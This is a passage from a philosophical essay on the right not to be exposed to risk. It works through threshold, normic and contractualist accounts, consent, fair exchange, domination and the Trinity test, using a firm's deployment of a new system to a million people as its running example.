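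*Knowledge and practical reason* (2008), Brown's survey of the debate, warns that intuitions about propriety may concern the agent, her character or other easily confused things, so the example of the firm cannot refute encroachment by itself. But the rival diagnosis has a practical advantage. If knowledge depended on the number of users, an engineer's claim to know that the system is safe could become false because of a sale, and a reader would have to know how many users she had in mind. If only the standard for relying on that knowledge changes, her report can stay the same, and whoever approves the release for a million people can ask for the £50,000 test without suggesting that she was wrong.

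## A right not to be exposed to risk

Suppose the engineers know their system is safe and the firm has paid for every test worth its cost. One of the million people exposed may still object that the firm had no right to endanger her. She is not criticising its evidence, and pointing out how much good the system does for people in general would not obviously answer her. Many philosophers hold that people have a right not to be harmed by others, and some add a right not to be exposed by others to a risk of harm. If she has that further right, the firm owes her a justification even if she is never harmed.

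### The sleeping victim

Suppose a man plays Russian roulette on a sleeping person and the chamber is empty. He causes neither injury nor fear, but Smith thinks he still infringes the sleeper's rights, and points to three signs of this. No amount of pleasure, for the man or anyone else, could justify the act. A bystander could use force to stop him, perhaps extreme force. The state could also punish him, perhaps severely. In *Rights, Explanation, and Risks*, McCarthy (1997) points out that nobody may use force to prevent rudeness, though it is also wrong.

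It is harder to say what such a right protects. Claire Finkelstein argues that bearing a risk is itself a harm. *Risk and Rights* (Steigleder 2012) summarises Stephen Perry's opposing argument, which concerns workers who breathe a toxin that gives about a quarter of adult men a severe respiratory disease. In a deterministic world, each man's constitution already settles whether he will fall ill. The 25% figure therefore describes the group, and we apply it to each man only because we don't know enough about him. Similarly, if the firm's system has no lethal defect, it was never going to hurt anybody. Perry still thinks imposing a risk can infringe people's rights, because they have an interest in the security of their basic interests as well as in those interests themselves. Smith does not try to settle whether risk is a harm, since the answer would not tell us which risks people have a right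 against.

### Toast and 100,000 revolvers

The simplest proposal is the Risk Thesis, that people have a right that others not impose any risk of harm on them. This right rules out roulette, but it also covers everyday acts such as making toast, which exposes a neighbour to a tiny risk, perhaps one in billions, of dying in a fire. If infringing a right is always wrong, hardly any action is permissible, which is known as the problem of paralysis. Robert Nozick, whose *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) is a classic defence of natural rights, found it difficult to see how a theory of such rights could deal with risk.

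Steigleder replies that everyone has a right not to be exposed to a relevant risk without sufficient reason, but also a right, within limits, to do things that put others at risk. Generally permitting some risks would do too much damage to the well-being of the people exposed, while generally prohibiting others would take away too much of everyone's freedom. The risk from making toast seems to be one we must tolerate for the sake of freedom. A firm that releases a product to a million people can also appeal to its freedom, but it would need to explain why that freedom extends to a release on that scale.

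A different solution is the High Risk Thesis, that people have a right only against risks above some threshold. Judith Jarvis Thomson suggested this view before rejecting it. Smith supposes, for the sake of argument, that the threshold is 1 in 500,000. Making toast then infringes nobody's rights, while roulette with an ordinary six-chambered revolver, at 1 in 6, clearly does. But suppose the man first picks a revolver at random from 100,000, only one of which contains a bullet. If each has six chambers, the probability that he kills the sleeper is

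1/(100,000 × 6) = 1 in 600,000,

which is below the threshold. Yet he still could not justify pulling the trigger by saying that he enjoys it, and a bystander could still stop him by force. Lowering the threshold would not help for long, because he could always use more revolvers.

McCarthy's example of the man with the toxic chemical raises a different difficulty, because the man could instead dump it in a pond he shares with one neighbour. In Smith's version, this gives the neighbour a 1 in 1,000 chance of exposure to a harmful quantity, while dumping it in the river gives each person downstream a 1 in a million chance. (In McCarthy's own version, the neighbour's risk is 1 in 100,000 and the harm is death.) On the High Risk Thesis, only dumping it in the pond would infringe anyone's rights, so other things being equal the man should choose the river, which spreads the danger among more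 people. But the expected number of people harmed is 1 for the river and 0.001 for the pond, and the river has about a 63% chance of harming somebody.

### Independent and shared risks

The firm could defend its deployment in the same way, because each person's risk is again 1 in a million. The firm's risks all depend on one defect, whereas those at the river are independent, but the High Risk Thesis gives the same verdict in both cases because it applies to each person's risk separately. The Risk Thesis also treats the two cases alike, because it implies that the firm and the man at the river each infringe a million rights of equal weight. Someone who thinks a small chance of a thousand deaths is worse than a large chance of one or two, or the reverse, needs a reason other than each person's individual right.

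Thresholds also let risks accumulate. Suppose that 1,000 firms each deploy a system like this one to the same million people, and that defects in different systems are independent. No firm exceeds the threshold of 1 in 500,000, but each person now faces a risk of about 1 in 1,000. The expected number of deaths is 1,000, and the chance that at least one system is defective is

1 − 0.999^1,000 ≈ 63.2%.

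A person could have a one in a thousand chance of being killed without having a complaint, under the High Risk Thesis, against anybody.

### McCarthy's defence of the Risk Thesis

McCarthy defends the Risk Thesis by denying that infringing a right is always wrong. Suppose you are away on holiday, and I suddenly need a little of a drug you own to save my life. I may take it, but I must compensate you afterwards. Thomson explained this duty to compensate by saying that I infringed your right permissibly. She also held that whether one may infringe a right depends on how much good the infringement does and how much it harms the right-holder, so I could not take the drug just for pleasure, or if you needed it to save your own life.

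McCarthy measures the burden of a risk by multiplying the harm by its probability. A 10% chance of a ten-unit harm is as great a burden as a 1% chance of a hundred-unit harm, or the certainty of a one-unit harm. Making toast imposes a minute burden on a neighbour, so a small pleasure can justify it. Speeding needs a stronger reason, such as getting a badly injured person to hospital, and in normal circumstances nothing would justify exposing someone to high levels of radiation. Because the good required rises with the risk, McCarthy sees no need for a threshold.

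His view also gives a more plausible verdict on the chemical, since the man would infringe one right at the pond and a million at the river. But McCarthy admits that nobody has a clear theory of how rights combine. If their burdens add up, the firm's million small infringements amount to one expected death. The firm then has to ask whether the system does enough good to outweigh that death, which is very close to the expected-value rule. McCarthy thinks the good probably has to be much greater than the burden, in which case the right would still make a difference. If the good had to be ten times as great, for example, the firm would need to save about ten lives instead of one.

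Critics object that McCarthy trivializes rights. Smith finds it jarring that a desire for toast could outweigh anybody's right. Someone can reject that idea without thinking that rights are absolute. Many philosophers compare rights to trumps, which defeat at least some kinds of reason, however strong. Even Thomson, who resisted the comparison, allowed that rights might be "high cards". If pleasure can never justify infringing a right, then either making toast is wrong or it infringes no right.

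McCarthy replies that our discomfort with trivial infringements may be left over from the mistaken belief that rights are absolute. He also suspects that we do not take small risks to large numbers of people seriously enough, and that accepting the Risk Thesis might correct this. His reply is more persuasive about the firm than about toast, because few people would think it odd for one of the million to say that the firm owes her a reason, while it would seem absurd for a neighbour to demand a reason each time someone makes toast.

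### Compensation for risk

If infringing a right creates a debt, the Risk Thesis seems to imply that drivers owe money to everyone they pass. McCarthy avoids this by describing two ways to compensate someone for a risk. Under the Direct Payment Rule, the person who imposes the risk pays for the risk itself. Under the Natural Lottery Rule, he pays only if the harm occurs, but then pays for it in full. McCarthy argues that a guarantee of full payment already compensates everyone exposed, because they will be no worse off whether or not the harm occurs. He prefers this second rule because it requires far fewer payments and nobody has to work out how large the risk was.

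Suppose the firm must pay £2 million in compensation for each death. Direct payment would cost it £2 per person, or £2 million in total. Under the Natural Lottery Rule it would pay nothing if there were no defect, and about 1,000 × £2 million = £2 billion if there were. The expected cost is the same, but a firm with assets of £50 million could pay only £50,000 per death, so the guarantee would be worth 5p to each person instead of £2. At the river, where there would usually be only one or two claims, the same firm could pay in full. So when people share a single risk, a promise to compensate them for any harm is worth much less unless someone insures it. Money also cannot make the dead as well off as they would have been, so McCarthy's argument works best for injuries that money can fully compensate.

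McCarthy accepts the more surprising consequence that people have no separate right against harm, because harming someone for certain is just imposing a risk with a probability of one. On his view, if a defect kills a thousand people, the firm wronged them no more than it wronged the survivors when it deployed the system, although it owes compensation only for the deaths. This resembles Clifford's claim that the shipowner's guilt does not depend on whether the ship sinks, and it faces the same objection.

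### Whether intentions explain the difference

A defender of the Risk Thesis still has to explain why a man may make toast but may not play roulette with 100,000 revolvers. McCarthy considers someone who drives in the country every Sunday, which puts Jones, who lives near the road, at a 1 in a million risk of death. This seems permissible, but it seems wrong for the driver to get the same pleasure by playing roulette on Jones with a million-chamber gun, even though the burden and the benefit are the same. McCarthy, developing a suggestion of Thomson's, says the difference may be that the player intends to impose a risk, whereas the driver only foresees it.

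Smith tests this with a man whose toaster is broken. A third party offers to make him toast if he will play roulette on his neighbour with the 100,000 revolvers. The man wants breakfast and has no wish to endanger anybody, but if he agrees, he acts hardly any better than someone who plays for the thrill. Smith then imagines a man who doesn't want toast and switches on his toaster only to expose his neighbour to the tiny risk of fire. This man is malicious, but we would soon sympathise with him if the neighbour broke his fingers to stop him. Smith thinks the same cases defeat Sune Holm's variant, on which roulette is wrong because the risk to the victim is among the player's reasons for acting.

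Nozick had offered a different explanation, which is that playing Russian roulette on unwilling people has no value for society and is not a normal or important part of people's lives. Smith replies that making toast would be no worse if hardly anyone owned a toaster, and that playing roulette on innocent people would not become acceptable if it were a custom.

If Smith is right, the firm cannot defend itself just by saying it never meant to endanger anyone. A developer who exposes people to danger for a trivial benefit may act almost as badly as one who wants to endanger them. But Smith's examples do not show that every foreseen risk is like the roulette case, so he needs another way to distinguish that case from the toast case.

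### Risk as the need for an explanation

Smith's solution is to change what we mean by risk. *Varieties of Risk* (Ebert, Smith and Durbach 2020) defends a pluralist view, on which risk can mean either the probability of an outcome or how normal it would be. Smith applies the second sense to the right against risk. The bullet has to be in some chamber, and the one that fires is as normal a place for it as any other. The sleeper's death would therefore need no special explanation, however many revolvers there were. But if a neighbour died because someone made toast, that would need a special explanation. Perhaps the wiring was faulty or there was a gas leak, and nobody raised the alarm.

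An abnormal outcome, in this sense, is one that calls for an explanation, not simply a rare one. In *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk*, Smith compares a bus ride that normally takes no more than 20 minutes with a poker hand that beats three of a kind. If the ride takes longer, something must have gone wrong, such as a breakdown or roadworks, whereas an opponent who is dealt the better hand was lucky and there is nothing more to explain.

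Smith calls risk in this sense normic risk. He ranks all the ways the world might be by how normal they are. If someone comes to harm in at least one of the most normal ways an act could turn out, the harm has an abnormality of 0 and the normic risk is as high as it can be. If harm occurs only in less normal cases, its abnormality is the number of ranks by which the most normal of those cases falls below the top rank. Higher abnormality means lower risk. According to the Normic High Risk Thesis, each person has a right that others not act in a way that lowers the abnormality of harm to that person below a threshold.

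The three theses give different answers to whether an act infringes anyone's right:

| | Probability of harm to each person | Risk Thesis | High Risk Thesis (threshold 1 in 500,000) | Normic High Risk Thesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roulette, one revolver | 1 in 6 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Roulette, 100,000 revolvers | 1 in 600,000 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Making toast | Perhaps one in billions | Yes | No | No |
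| Chemical in the pond | 1 in 1,000 | Yes | Yes | Yes, if harm would need no special explanation |
| Chemical in the river | 1 in a million | Yes | No | Yes, if harm would need no special explanation |

Normic risk also behaves differently when many people are exposed. Writing ab(X) for the abnormality of X, Smith has the rule

ab(X or Y) = the smaller of ab(X) and ab(Y),

because explaining that X or Y happened only takes an explanation of whichever is easier to explain. Suppose it would be fairly normal for the river to harm somebody. Then it would be just as normal for it to harm some particular person, and if all million people are in the same position, each is at high normic risk. The man can no longer avoid infringing rights by spreading the danger.

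Smith assumes that the amount of the chemical people take in varies by chance, and that the largest amounts are harmful. Harm would then need no special explanation, so dumping the chemical in the river infringes a million rights. But suppose a high fence and penalties for trespass keep people away from the water. Anyone who came to harm must have climbed the fence, so the normic risk is low, and dumping the chemical may infringe no rights. The man should then prefer the river to the pond, other things being equal, even if so many people live downstream that the chance of harming somebody is still 64%. Smith accepts this, and says that anyone who thinks the river is always worse should stop trying to derive that verdict from a right against risk.

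It is not obvious why people should have a right against normic risk in particular. Smith tentatively answers by appealing to responsibility. If making toast leads to a fatal fire, the man who made it is not fully responsible, because the fire also depended on things outside his awareness and control. But the man with the revolver is fully responsible if the sleeper dies, however unlikely the death was. This reason for reduced responsibility applies less well to the firm than to the man making toast. A hidden defect may be as hard to foresee as faulty wiring, but the firm built the system and had more control over what went into it.

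### Whether justified belief then permits deployment

Smith has also used normalcy to explain justified belief. Roughly, evidence justifies a belief if it would be abnormal for the belief to be false given that evidence. Someone who holds one of a thousand lottery tickets is not justified in believing that it will lose, because a win would need no special explanation. Someone who has read a good survey of a ship may be justified in believing that the ship is sound, because otherwise the surveyor must have missed something.

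If we combine the two accounts, justified belief does more to permit action than it did in the firm's original argument. If the firm is justified, in this sense, in believing that its system will not hurt anybody, then a death would be abnormal on its evidence. If a death would be abnormal enough to meet the threshold for the right, the firm infringes nobody's right by deploying. Clifford's shipowner fails this test because what he knew about his ship would have made its sinking easy to explain. He was not justified in believing that the ship was sound, and he infringed his passengers' rights even if it arrived safely.

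Whether the firm passes depends on where its 99.9% confidence comes from. If it knows only that one in a thousand systems of this type has a lethal defect, no special explanation would be needed for this system to be defective, or for a particular user to be among those it kills. The firm would then be in much the same position as the man with many revolvers, and would infringe a million rights. If its confidence comes from a thorough examination, a defect would mean that an instrument had failed or an engineer had overlooked something, and the firm might infringe no rights. Each person's chance of death is 1 in a million either way, so she may reasonably ask why her complaint should depend on how the firm arrived at its figure.

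Smith's decision rule allows someone to ignore sufficiently abnormal outcomes and weigh the rest by probability, as most people do when they ignore the chance of a fatal crash on a short drive to the shops. Björn Lundgren and H. Orri Stefánsson object that this lets people ignore dangers they could easily reduce. Smith, in *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory*, answers that what is abnormal depends on the evidence. A person with no symptoms and no known tick bite may ignore the possibility of Lyme disease when she books a holiday, but not after she finds a bite. He adds that she is always free to consider the possibility. But suppose the firm has examined its system thoroughly and is deciding whether to buy the cheap alarm that would halve the deaths from a defect. If a defect is abnormal enough, Smith's rule permits the firm to save the money. Bolinger would call this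 reckless unless the evidence was strong enough to discard the possibility of a defect. The million people would have more reason to agree with her than the traveller would, because the traveller risks only her own health when she ignores Lyme disease.

Small doubts can also go uncounted when they should add up. Smith describes a damaged building whose roof rests on 20 supports and will fall if any of them fails. Someone has tested each support carefully, so each failure would be abnormal. By the rule for "or", it would be no less abnormal for at least one to fail, even if this is likely. The same is true of the system with 1,000 independent parts, which has about a 63% chance of containing at least one faulty part. If a failure in any part would be equally abnormal, the firm can still be justified in believing that every part is sound, and it may infringe nobody's right against normic risk.

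Smith leaves the roof as an open problem for his decision rule, and does not think a purely probabilistic threshold would solve it. As for the right itself, he notes that one could accept both high-risk theses and prohibit risks that are high in either sense. If a faulty part gave each user a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying, a user's overall risk would be 0.63 × 0.001, or about 1 in 1,600. That is well above the threshold of 1 in 500,000, so she would have a complaint after all. In *Privileged Worlds, Additivity and Maximal Risk* (2026), Smith replies to critics who say that risks "add up". He argues that reinterpreting maximal normic risk can partly meet their objection.

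### A system with no track record

Toasters, buses and ships are familiar, so people know roughly what normally happens with them. Suppose the firm's system is the first of its kind, and nobody can yet say what its normal behaviour is. Then it is unclear whether a user's death would call for a special explanation or would just be one of the things such systems do.

Perhaps no outcome is more normal than any other until someone has established what to expect. Smith shows that if all the outcomes of a lottery are equally normal and one of them has to happen, each has an abnormality of 0. If a new system were like this, the normic risk of a death would be maximal, and deploying the system would infringe the rights of everyone exposed, however low the firm thought the probability was. This would be a demanding standard for the first vaccine or the first passenger aircraft, but a developer could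 meet it by finding evidence that made a death surprising.

A case about radon, a radioactive gas that some building materials release, illustrates what such evidence might be. Lundgren and Stefánsson say that high levels of radon would be very abnormal but that builders should not ignore them. Smith replies that a high level in one batch needs special explanation if someone has tested that batch thoroughly and found it safe, but not if the builders know only that these materials release little radon on average. The firm can therefore make a fatal defect abnormal without years of public use, provided that it tests the particular system it plans to deploy. A low average failure rate in other firms' products would not be enough.

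But the tests make a death surprising only in the conditions they cover. If trained staff used the system for a month and the public will use it for years, a death in the second year already has an explanation, which is that nobody had tested the system for that long. Understanding how a system works can support expectations about conditions that weren't tested. Engineers who build a bridge of a new shape from familiar steel can calculate the loads on it, so its collapse would be surprising even though nobody has crossed a bridge like it. A firm that knows its system passed the tests, but not why, has less reason to expect it to behave the same way in other conditions.

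The answer can also depend on how we describe the firm's action. A death may seem abnormal if we describe the firm as "releasing a new product", but much less so if we describe it as "giving a million people the first system of its kind". Smith thinks the right description is fairly clear in his examples, but admits that harder cases may need a more principled way to choose. For a new technology, the choice of description may determine whether anyone's rights are at stake, and the firm has an interest in the more familiar one.

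The firm could release the system to a few people first to learn what normally happens. On Smith's account, though, those early users may be at high normic risk because nobody knows yet what normally happens, and the firm would then infringe their rights unless they had agreed to take part. Clifford thought people often have a duty to act on probabilities in order to get evidence. A right against risk would limit whom they may expose to danger when they do this.

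## Consent and what might replace it

A firm that tries its system on a few volunteers can get consent from each of them. It cannot get consent from every one of a million people, because it will fail to reach some and others will refuse. Requiring everyone's consent would therefore prohibit almost every new technology. Anyone who wants to avoid that, but thinks the firm owes these people more than a calculation that the expected benefits outweigh the harms, needs a substitute for individual consent.

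### Why everyone cannot have a veto

Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, considers a rule that permits a risk only if everyone exposed to it actually consents. You could then stop me from driving in your town, and I could stop you from heating your house with coal, because the smoke endangers my health. The result would be "a society of stalemates". Doing nothing is often risky too. For example, a person who vetoes a vaccine may leave her neighbours exposed to the disease.

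Even very agreeable people would block most projects if there were enough of them. Suppose that each of the million people has only a 1 in a million chance of refusing, and that they decide independently. The chance that all of them agree is

0.999999^1,000,000 ≈ 37%.

If each of a million people independently has a 1 in 100,000 chance of refusing, the chance that they all consent is less than 0.005%. Someone who doesn't mind the risk could also refuse in the hope of being paid to consent.

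Mike Martin and Roland Schinzinger, who wrote a textbook on engineering ethics, proposed informed consent as the main test for new technology. Van de Poel (2015), in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, raises two difficulties. First, the risks from nanoparticles in sunscreen fall largely on individuals, but a nuclear meltdown threatens a whole district, so if everyone exposed must consent, one resident can veto the technology for everybody. Second, consent has to be informed, and the information about a new technology may not exist yet. Martin and Schinzinger suggested that a group representing the people exposed could consent for them. Van de Poel replies that if the group has to be unanimous, one member may still be able to veto the technology, and if a majority is enough, it is doubtful whether this is still informed consent.

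Consent works better when a few people bear a large risk. Hansson describes a gas leak at a chemical factory. If the managers send in the only competent repairman, he has a 90% chance of dying in an explosion after finishing the job. If they release the gas, each of 10,000 people nearby has a 0.1% chance of dying. The expected number of deaths is 0.9 if they send the repairman and 10 if they release the gas, but Hansson thinks a rational manager may still refuse to send him, because it would be unfair to him and infringe his rights. The managers could not ask 10,000 people for consent in time, but they could ask the repairman, and if he understood the danger and volunteered, the objection to sending him would be much weaker.

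### What people would agree to

One substitute for actual consent is what people would agree to if someone could ask them. Doctors use something similar when an unconscious patient needs an operation. In political philosophy, John Rawls imagined people choosing principles for their society without knowing what position they would occupy in it. If everyone choosing this way would permit a risk, one person's actual refusal might look like an attempt to get a better deal than others.

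Hansson objects that people in Rawls's situation need not share a rule for deciding under uncertainty. Someone who maximises expected value may agree to the firm releasing its system, while someone who follows Wald's rule of minimising the greatest possible loss will refuse. If we assume they all use the same rule, the rule settles the question and their agreement adds nothing.

Hypothetical consent is also weakest when applied to people who have actually refused, and they have the strongest complaint. A doctor may rely on what an unconscious patient would want, but not after the patient has woken up and said no.

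### Justifying the risk to each person

Contractualists, who follow the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, ask whether an action can be justified to each person separately. They hold that an action is right if and only if it follows a principle that nobody could reasonably reject (Rüger 2018, *On Ex Ante Contractualism*). People may object only on their own behalf, and different people's objections cannot be added together. Contractualists therefore conclude that we should save one person from death rather than spare any number of others a mild headache.

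*Contractualism and social risk* (Frick, 2015) extends this to risk with an example in which a virus will kill a million children unless we give them one of three vaccines.

| | Result | Strongest complaint ex ante | Strongest complaint ex post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine 1 | Every child survives with one leg paralysed | Certain paralysis of a leg | Paralysis of a leg |
| Vaccine 2 | Each child has a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death | A 0.1% chance of death | Death |
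| Vaccine 3 | 999,000 children stay healthy and 1,000 whom we can already identify die | Certain death | Death |

Each child's outcome under Vaccine 2 is independent of the others', so about 1,000 children will die if we choose it. Frick still prefers it to Vaccine 1. In Rüger's illustration, full health is worth 10 to one child, Ann, life with a paralysed leg is worth 8, and death is worth 0. Vaccine 2 is then worth 0.999 × 10 = 9.99 to her, and Vaccine 1 is worth 8. Someone who cared only about Ann would choose Vaccine 2, and the same is true for every other child. Whatever happens, we can tell each family that we did what was best for their child on the evidence we had.

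On the ex post view, Vaccine 1 is better because we can be practically certain that at least one child will die under Vaccine 2, and that child's complaint is stronger than a complaint about a paralysed leg. Frick objects that this view fails to distinguish Vaccine 2 from Vaccine 3, where we would be abandoning children whose identities we know.

If the two people the firm's system would save are among the million exposed, Frick's approach seems to permit deployment, because the system is more likely to save each person than to kill her. This justification comes close to consent, since well-informed people who cared only about their own survival would choose the system.

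Rüger replies with a story about a villain who has put 26 hostages in glass boxes. One box is of ordinary glass, and a shot at it will kill the person inside. The other 25 are of thick glass, which will stop bullets but crack, leaving the people inside disfigured and at a well-being of 9.5 instead of 10. You must choose between one shot at the ordinary box and 25 shots at the others. If you can see that a hostage called Zeta is in the ordinary box, contractualists will tell you to save her. Now suppose that the boxes are opaque and nobody knows who is in which. The expected loss to each hostage is

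- 10 × 1/26 ≈ 0.38 from the single shot
- 0.5 × 25/26 ≈ 0.48 from the 25 shots.

The single shot is better for everyone ex ante, so Frick has to accept letting the villain kill somebody. Rüger cannot see why it should matter that the boxes are opaque. A defender of Frick could answer that the hostages might choose the single shot. But if someone looked inside the boxes before the villain fired, the justification would no longer hold for the person about to die.

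Under ex ante contractualism, the number of people exposed can also make no difference to the decision. Suppose one identified patient will die without the firm's system. Her claim is much stronger than the complaint of anyone who faces a 1 in a million risk, so an ex ante contractualist should favour deployment even if ten million people are exposed and the expected number of deaths is ten. Rüger also counts this priority for identified people among the view's troubling implications.

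He concludes that contractualists should adopt an amended ex post approach. But *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (2012) describes a dilemma for both sides. If objections may appeal to actual outcomes, it becomes hard to justify the risks of most public policy. Limiting objections to expected outcomes makes it unclear how contractualism differs from cost-benefit analysis.

The ex post approach is hard to apply to the firm's case because there is a 99.9% chance that nobody will die. If a possible death counts as much as an actual one, almost no new product is permissible. If we instead discount the complaint by the 0.1% chance that someone will die, it is still 1,000 times as strong as each person's ex ante complaint about a 1 in a million risk, even though both views rely on the same evidence.

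### A fair exchange of risks

Hansson starts from a right not to be exposed to risk and looks for the conditions that override it. He rejects a rule that weighs total benefits against total risks, because it would let us endanger one person to benefit another. He also rejects a rule that each risk must benefit the person who bears it, because it would forbid a stranger from driving through a town whose residents gain nothing from the trip.

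I do gain from a system in which all of us may drive, and Hansson extends this idea to exchanges between different kinds of risk. Suppose a factory near you makes a product you don't use, and its emissions slightly endanger your health. A distant factory makes something you use and endangers its own neighbours, one of whom uses the product made near you. You and that neighbour each bear a risk for the other's benefit. This exchange could still be unfair, as in a society where one class does all the dangerous work and is only marginally better off than it would be outside society. Hansson's final rule is that nobody should be exposed to a risk unless the exposure is part of an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage.

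This explains why ordinary driving is permissible without assuming that pedestrians have agreed to it. It also requires the firm to explain to each of the million people what she gets from the wider exchange and why her share is fair. A large total benefit is not enough if all of it goes to people in another country.

Hansson calls the rule preliminary, and its vagueness is a serious problem for a new technology. A firm could claim that almost any product belongs to a beneficial system because everybody benefits from innovation in general. Someone could also accept that an exchange was fair and still prefer not to take part.

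### Paying for the harm

Compensation could make the exchange fairer by returning some of the benefits to people who lose from it. But an ex ante justification for imposing a risk does not automatically require compensation. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that ex ante contractualism cannot explain why victims of socially beneficial but risky practices should receive a reasonable amount of compensation. If the practice was in a victim's interest beforehand, that seems to answer any complaint she makes after the accident.

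There is also a practical difficulty, which Hansson illustrates with three chemicals that each cause cancer in an extra 0.5% of the people exposed to them.

- Chemical A causes a rare cancer that almost nobody else gets, so doctors can identify the five victims.
- Chemical B raises the rate of leukaemia from 1% to 1.5%. An investigator can detect the increase, but cannot tell which five of the 15 patients owe their illness to the chemical.
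- Chemical C raises the rate of lung cancer from 10% to 10.5%, which is too small a change to distinguish from chance.

A promise to pay anyone who can prove that the chemical harmed them would help only the victims of chemical A. A government could instead pay all 15 leukaemia patients, including the ten whom the chemical did not harm. With chemical C, nobody may realise that anyone is owed money.

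The main objection is that paying people afterwards does not mean they consented to the risk, since they might have refused it at any price.

### Public approval and a way to stop

A legislature or regulator can decide for a whole population without giving each person a veto. It can also compare benefits and losses that the firm has no authority to weigh for other people. But a majority can vote to sacrifice a minority, so van de Poel treats approval by a democratically legitimate body as only one of 16 conditions.

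Van de Poel regards the introduction of a new technology as a social experiment, because people discover some of its effects only by using it. The philosopher David Collingridge described the resulting dilemma. Early on, a technology is easy to change but its effects are hard to predict, and by the time they are clear, society may depend on it too heavily to change it. Van de Poel concludes that developers should first exhaust other reasonable ways of learning about the risks, then introduce the technology gradually, monitor it and be willing to stop. The people exposed should be informed, have influence over the experiment and be able to withdraw. He also requires protection for vulnerable people, a fair distribution of hazards and benefits, and compensation for irreversible harm.

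Starting small can make a large difference. Suppose the firm begins with 3,000 volunteers, that any death would come to light at once, and that the firm would then stop. If the system has the defect, the chance that at least one volunteer dies is

1 − 0.999^3,000 ≈ 95%.

There is about a 5% chance that the trial misses the defect, in which case the firm goes on to expose the other 997,000 people and kills about 997 of them. Counting the three expected deaths among the volunteers, the expected number of deaths is now

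0.001 × (3 + 0.05 × 997) ≈ 0.05,

compared with 1 if the firm releases the system to everyone immediately. The firm can also ask 3,000 people for their consent. If they all survive, the probability of a defect falls to about 0.00005, and the risk to each remaining person to about 1 in 20 million.

Van de Poel's conditions are harder to meet when everybody shares the danger. A person can stop using a sunscreen, but the neighbour of a nuclear power station can withdraw only by moving house. The ability to stop also protects people little if the first failure is a catastrophe. Van de Poel says that his conditions are not a checklist and that stronger moral reasons can override them. Somebody therefore has to decide when to override a condition, and if the developer decides, the people exposed still rely on its goodwill.

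### Living at someone else's discretion

In 2018 some residents of Chandler, Arizona, threw rocks at self-driving cars that Google was testing on their streets. One of the cars had nearly hit a ten-year-old boy. His father said he did not want to be the company's "real-world mistake", and his mother complained that nobody had asked them whether they wanted to take part. Maheshwari and Nyholm (2022), in *Dominating Risk Impositions*, argue that the testing wronged the protesters by dominating them, even though the cars did not injure any of them.

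The idea comes from republican philosophers, in particular Philip Pettit. One person dominates another if he can interfere in her choices at will and with impunity, whether or not he does so. The standard example is a slave whose kind master lets him do as he likes. The slave is not free, because the master could change his mind, however unlikely that is. The slave may also have to keep the master in a good mood.

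According to Maheshwari and Nyholm, companies moved their tests from states such as California to Arizona to avoid stricter regulation, and no legal procedure required anyone to consult the residents. Arizona had approved the tests, so approval by a public body does not prevent domination if the people exposed have no part in the decision and no way to contest it. Maheshwari and Nyholm make the same complaint on behalf of office cleaners whose employers sent them, without warning them, into rooms that infected people had used early in the coronavirus pandemic. The cleaners could avoid the danger only by risking their jobs.

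If this is right, the firm cannot answer the complaint with better evidence of safety, just as a master cannot answer a complaint about his power over others by showing that he is kind. Suppose the firm's trial has reduced each person's risk to 1 in 20 million. People now have less reason to be afraid. But the firm could have gone ahead at much worse odds, it can change the system tomorrow without asking anyone, and nobody exposed to the risk can make it stop or answer for a mistake.

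Paying people does not solve the problem either, because those who accept the money may remain under the same power. Maheshwari and Nyholm suggest letting them take part in decisions about the risk, challenge those decisions and hold the decision-makers to account. They leave open what form this should take and whether it would be enough.

A critic can object that the account covers too much. Someone who plays frisbee in a park decides for himself to put strangers at slight risk, yet it seems absurd to call him a tyrant. Maheshwari and Nyholm answer that this may involve an element of domination, but that the benefits of letting people play often outweigh it. This is hard to reconcile with their earlier claim that a risk which creates a dominating relationship is likely to be impermissible whatever its benefits. The claim that benefits can outweigh domination is more modest and easier to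 defend. It also gives evidence of safety a limited role, since showing that a risk is very small may help to show that the benefits outweigh the complaint of domination, even though it does not remove the complaint.

### The Trinity test

On 16 July 1945 the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb, set off the first nuclear explosion at the Trinity site in New Mexico. The physicist Edward Teller had earlier raised the possibility that such a bomb would ignite the atmosphere, by heating the air until its nitrogen nuclei fused and released enough energy to keep the reaction spreading. Rudner was referring to this danger when he asked what probability of safety the scientists had required.

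The popular answer is "three in a million", which goes back to the novelist Pearl Buck's 1959 account of a conversation with Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders. In her account, Compton would have stopped the work if the chance of destroying the world had been greater than about three in a million, and the calculations came out slightly below that. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* includes a remark from the same story, that it would be "Better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to run the risk. The number has since circulated without its source. For example, John Clark (2001) says in a mailing-list message, *Re: Igniting the atmosphere ref*, that he has heard it but can't remember where.

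Hans Bethe, who led the project's theoretical physicists, remembered this differently. In a 1991 interview quoted by the Physics Forums user undefined314, he says that Emil Konopinski and a colleague had shown ignition to be "incredibly impossible". If Bethe is right, ignition had been ruled out, so Compton did not have a small probability to compare with a limit.

The surviving technical report, LA-602, does not support the number. Some retellings date it to six months before the test, but Inside Science dates it to 1946, so it cannot show exactly what the scientists had established by July 1945. The report compares the energy that hot air would gain from fusion with the energy it would lose as radiation. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react with one another, so the report deliberately uses assumptions that exaggerate the danger. It still finds that losses exceed gains at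 every temperature, although the margin becomes uncomfortably small at extreme temperatures, which the bombs then under consideration could not produce. It concludes that it is unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread, but it gives no probability and adds that the argument is complex, lacks a satisfactory experimental basis and needs further work.

If Compton did set a limit of three in a million, he set it for everyone on Earth. The world's population was about 2.3 billion, so a risk at that limit would have meant

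2,300,000,000 × 0.000003 = 6,900

expected deaths, in the form of a tiny chance that everybody would die. Hardly anyone outside the project knew that there was a question to ask.

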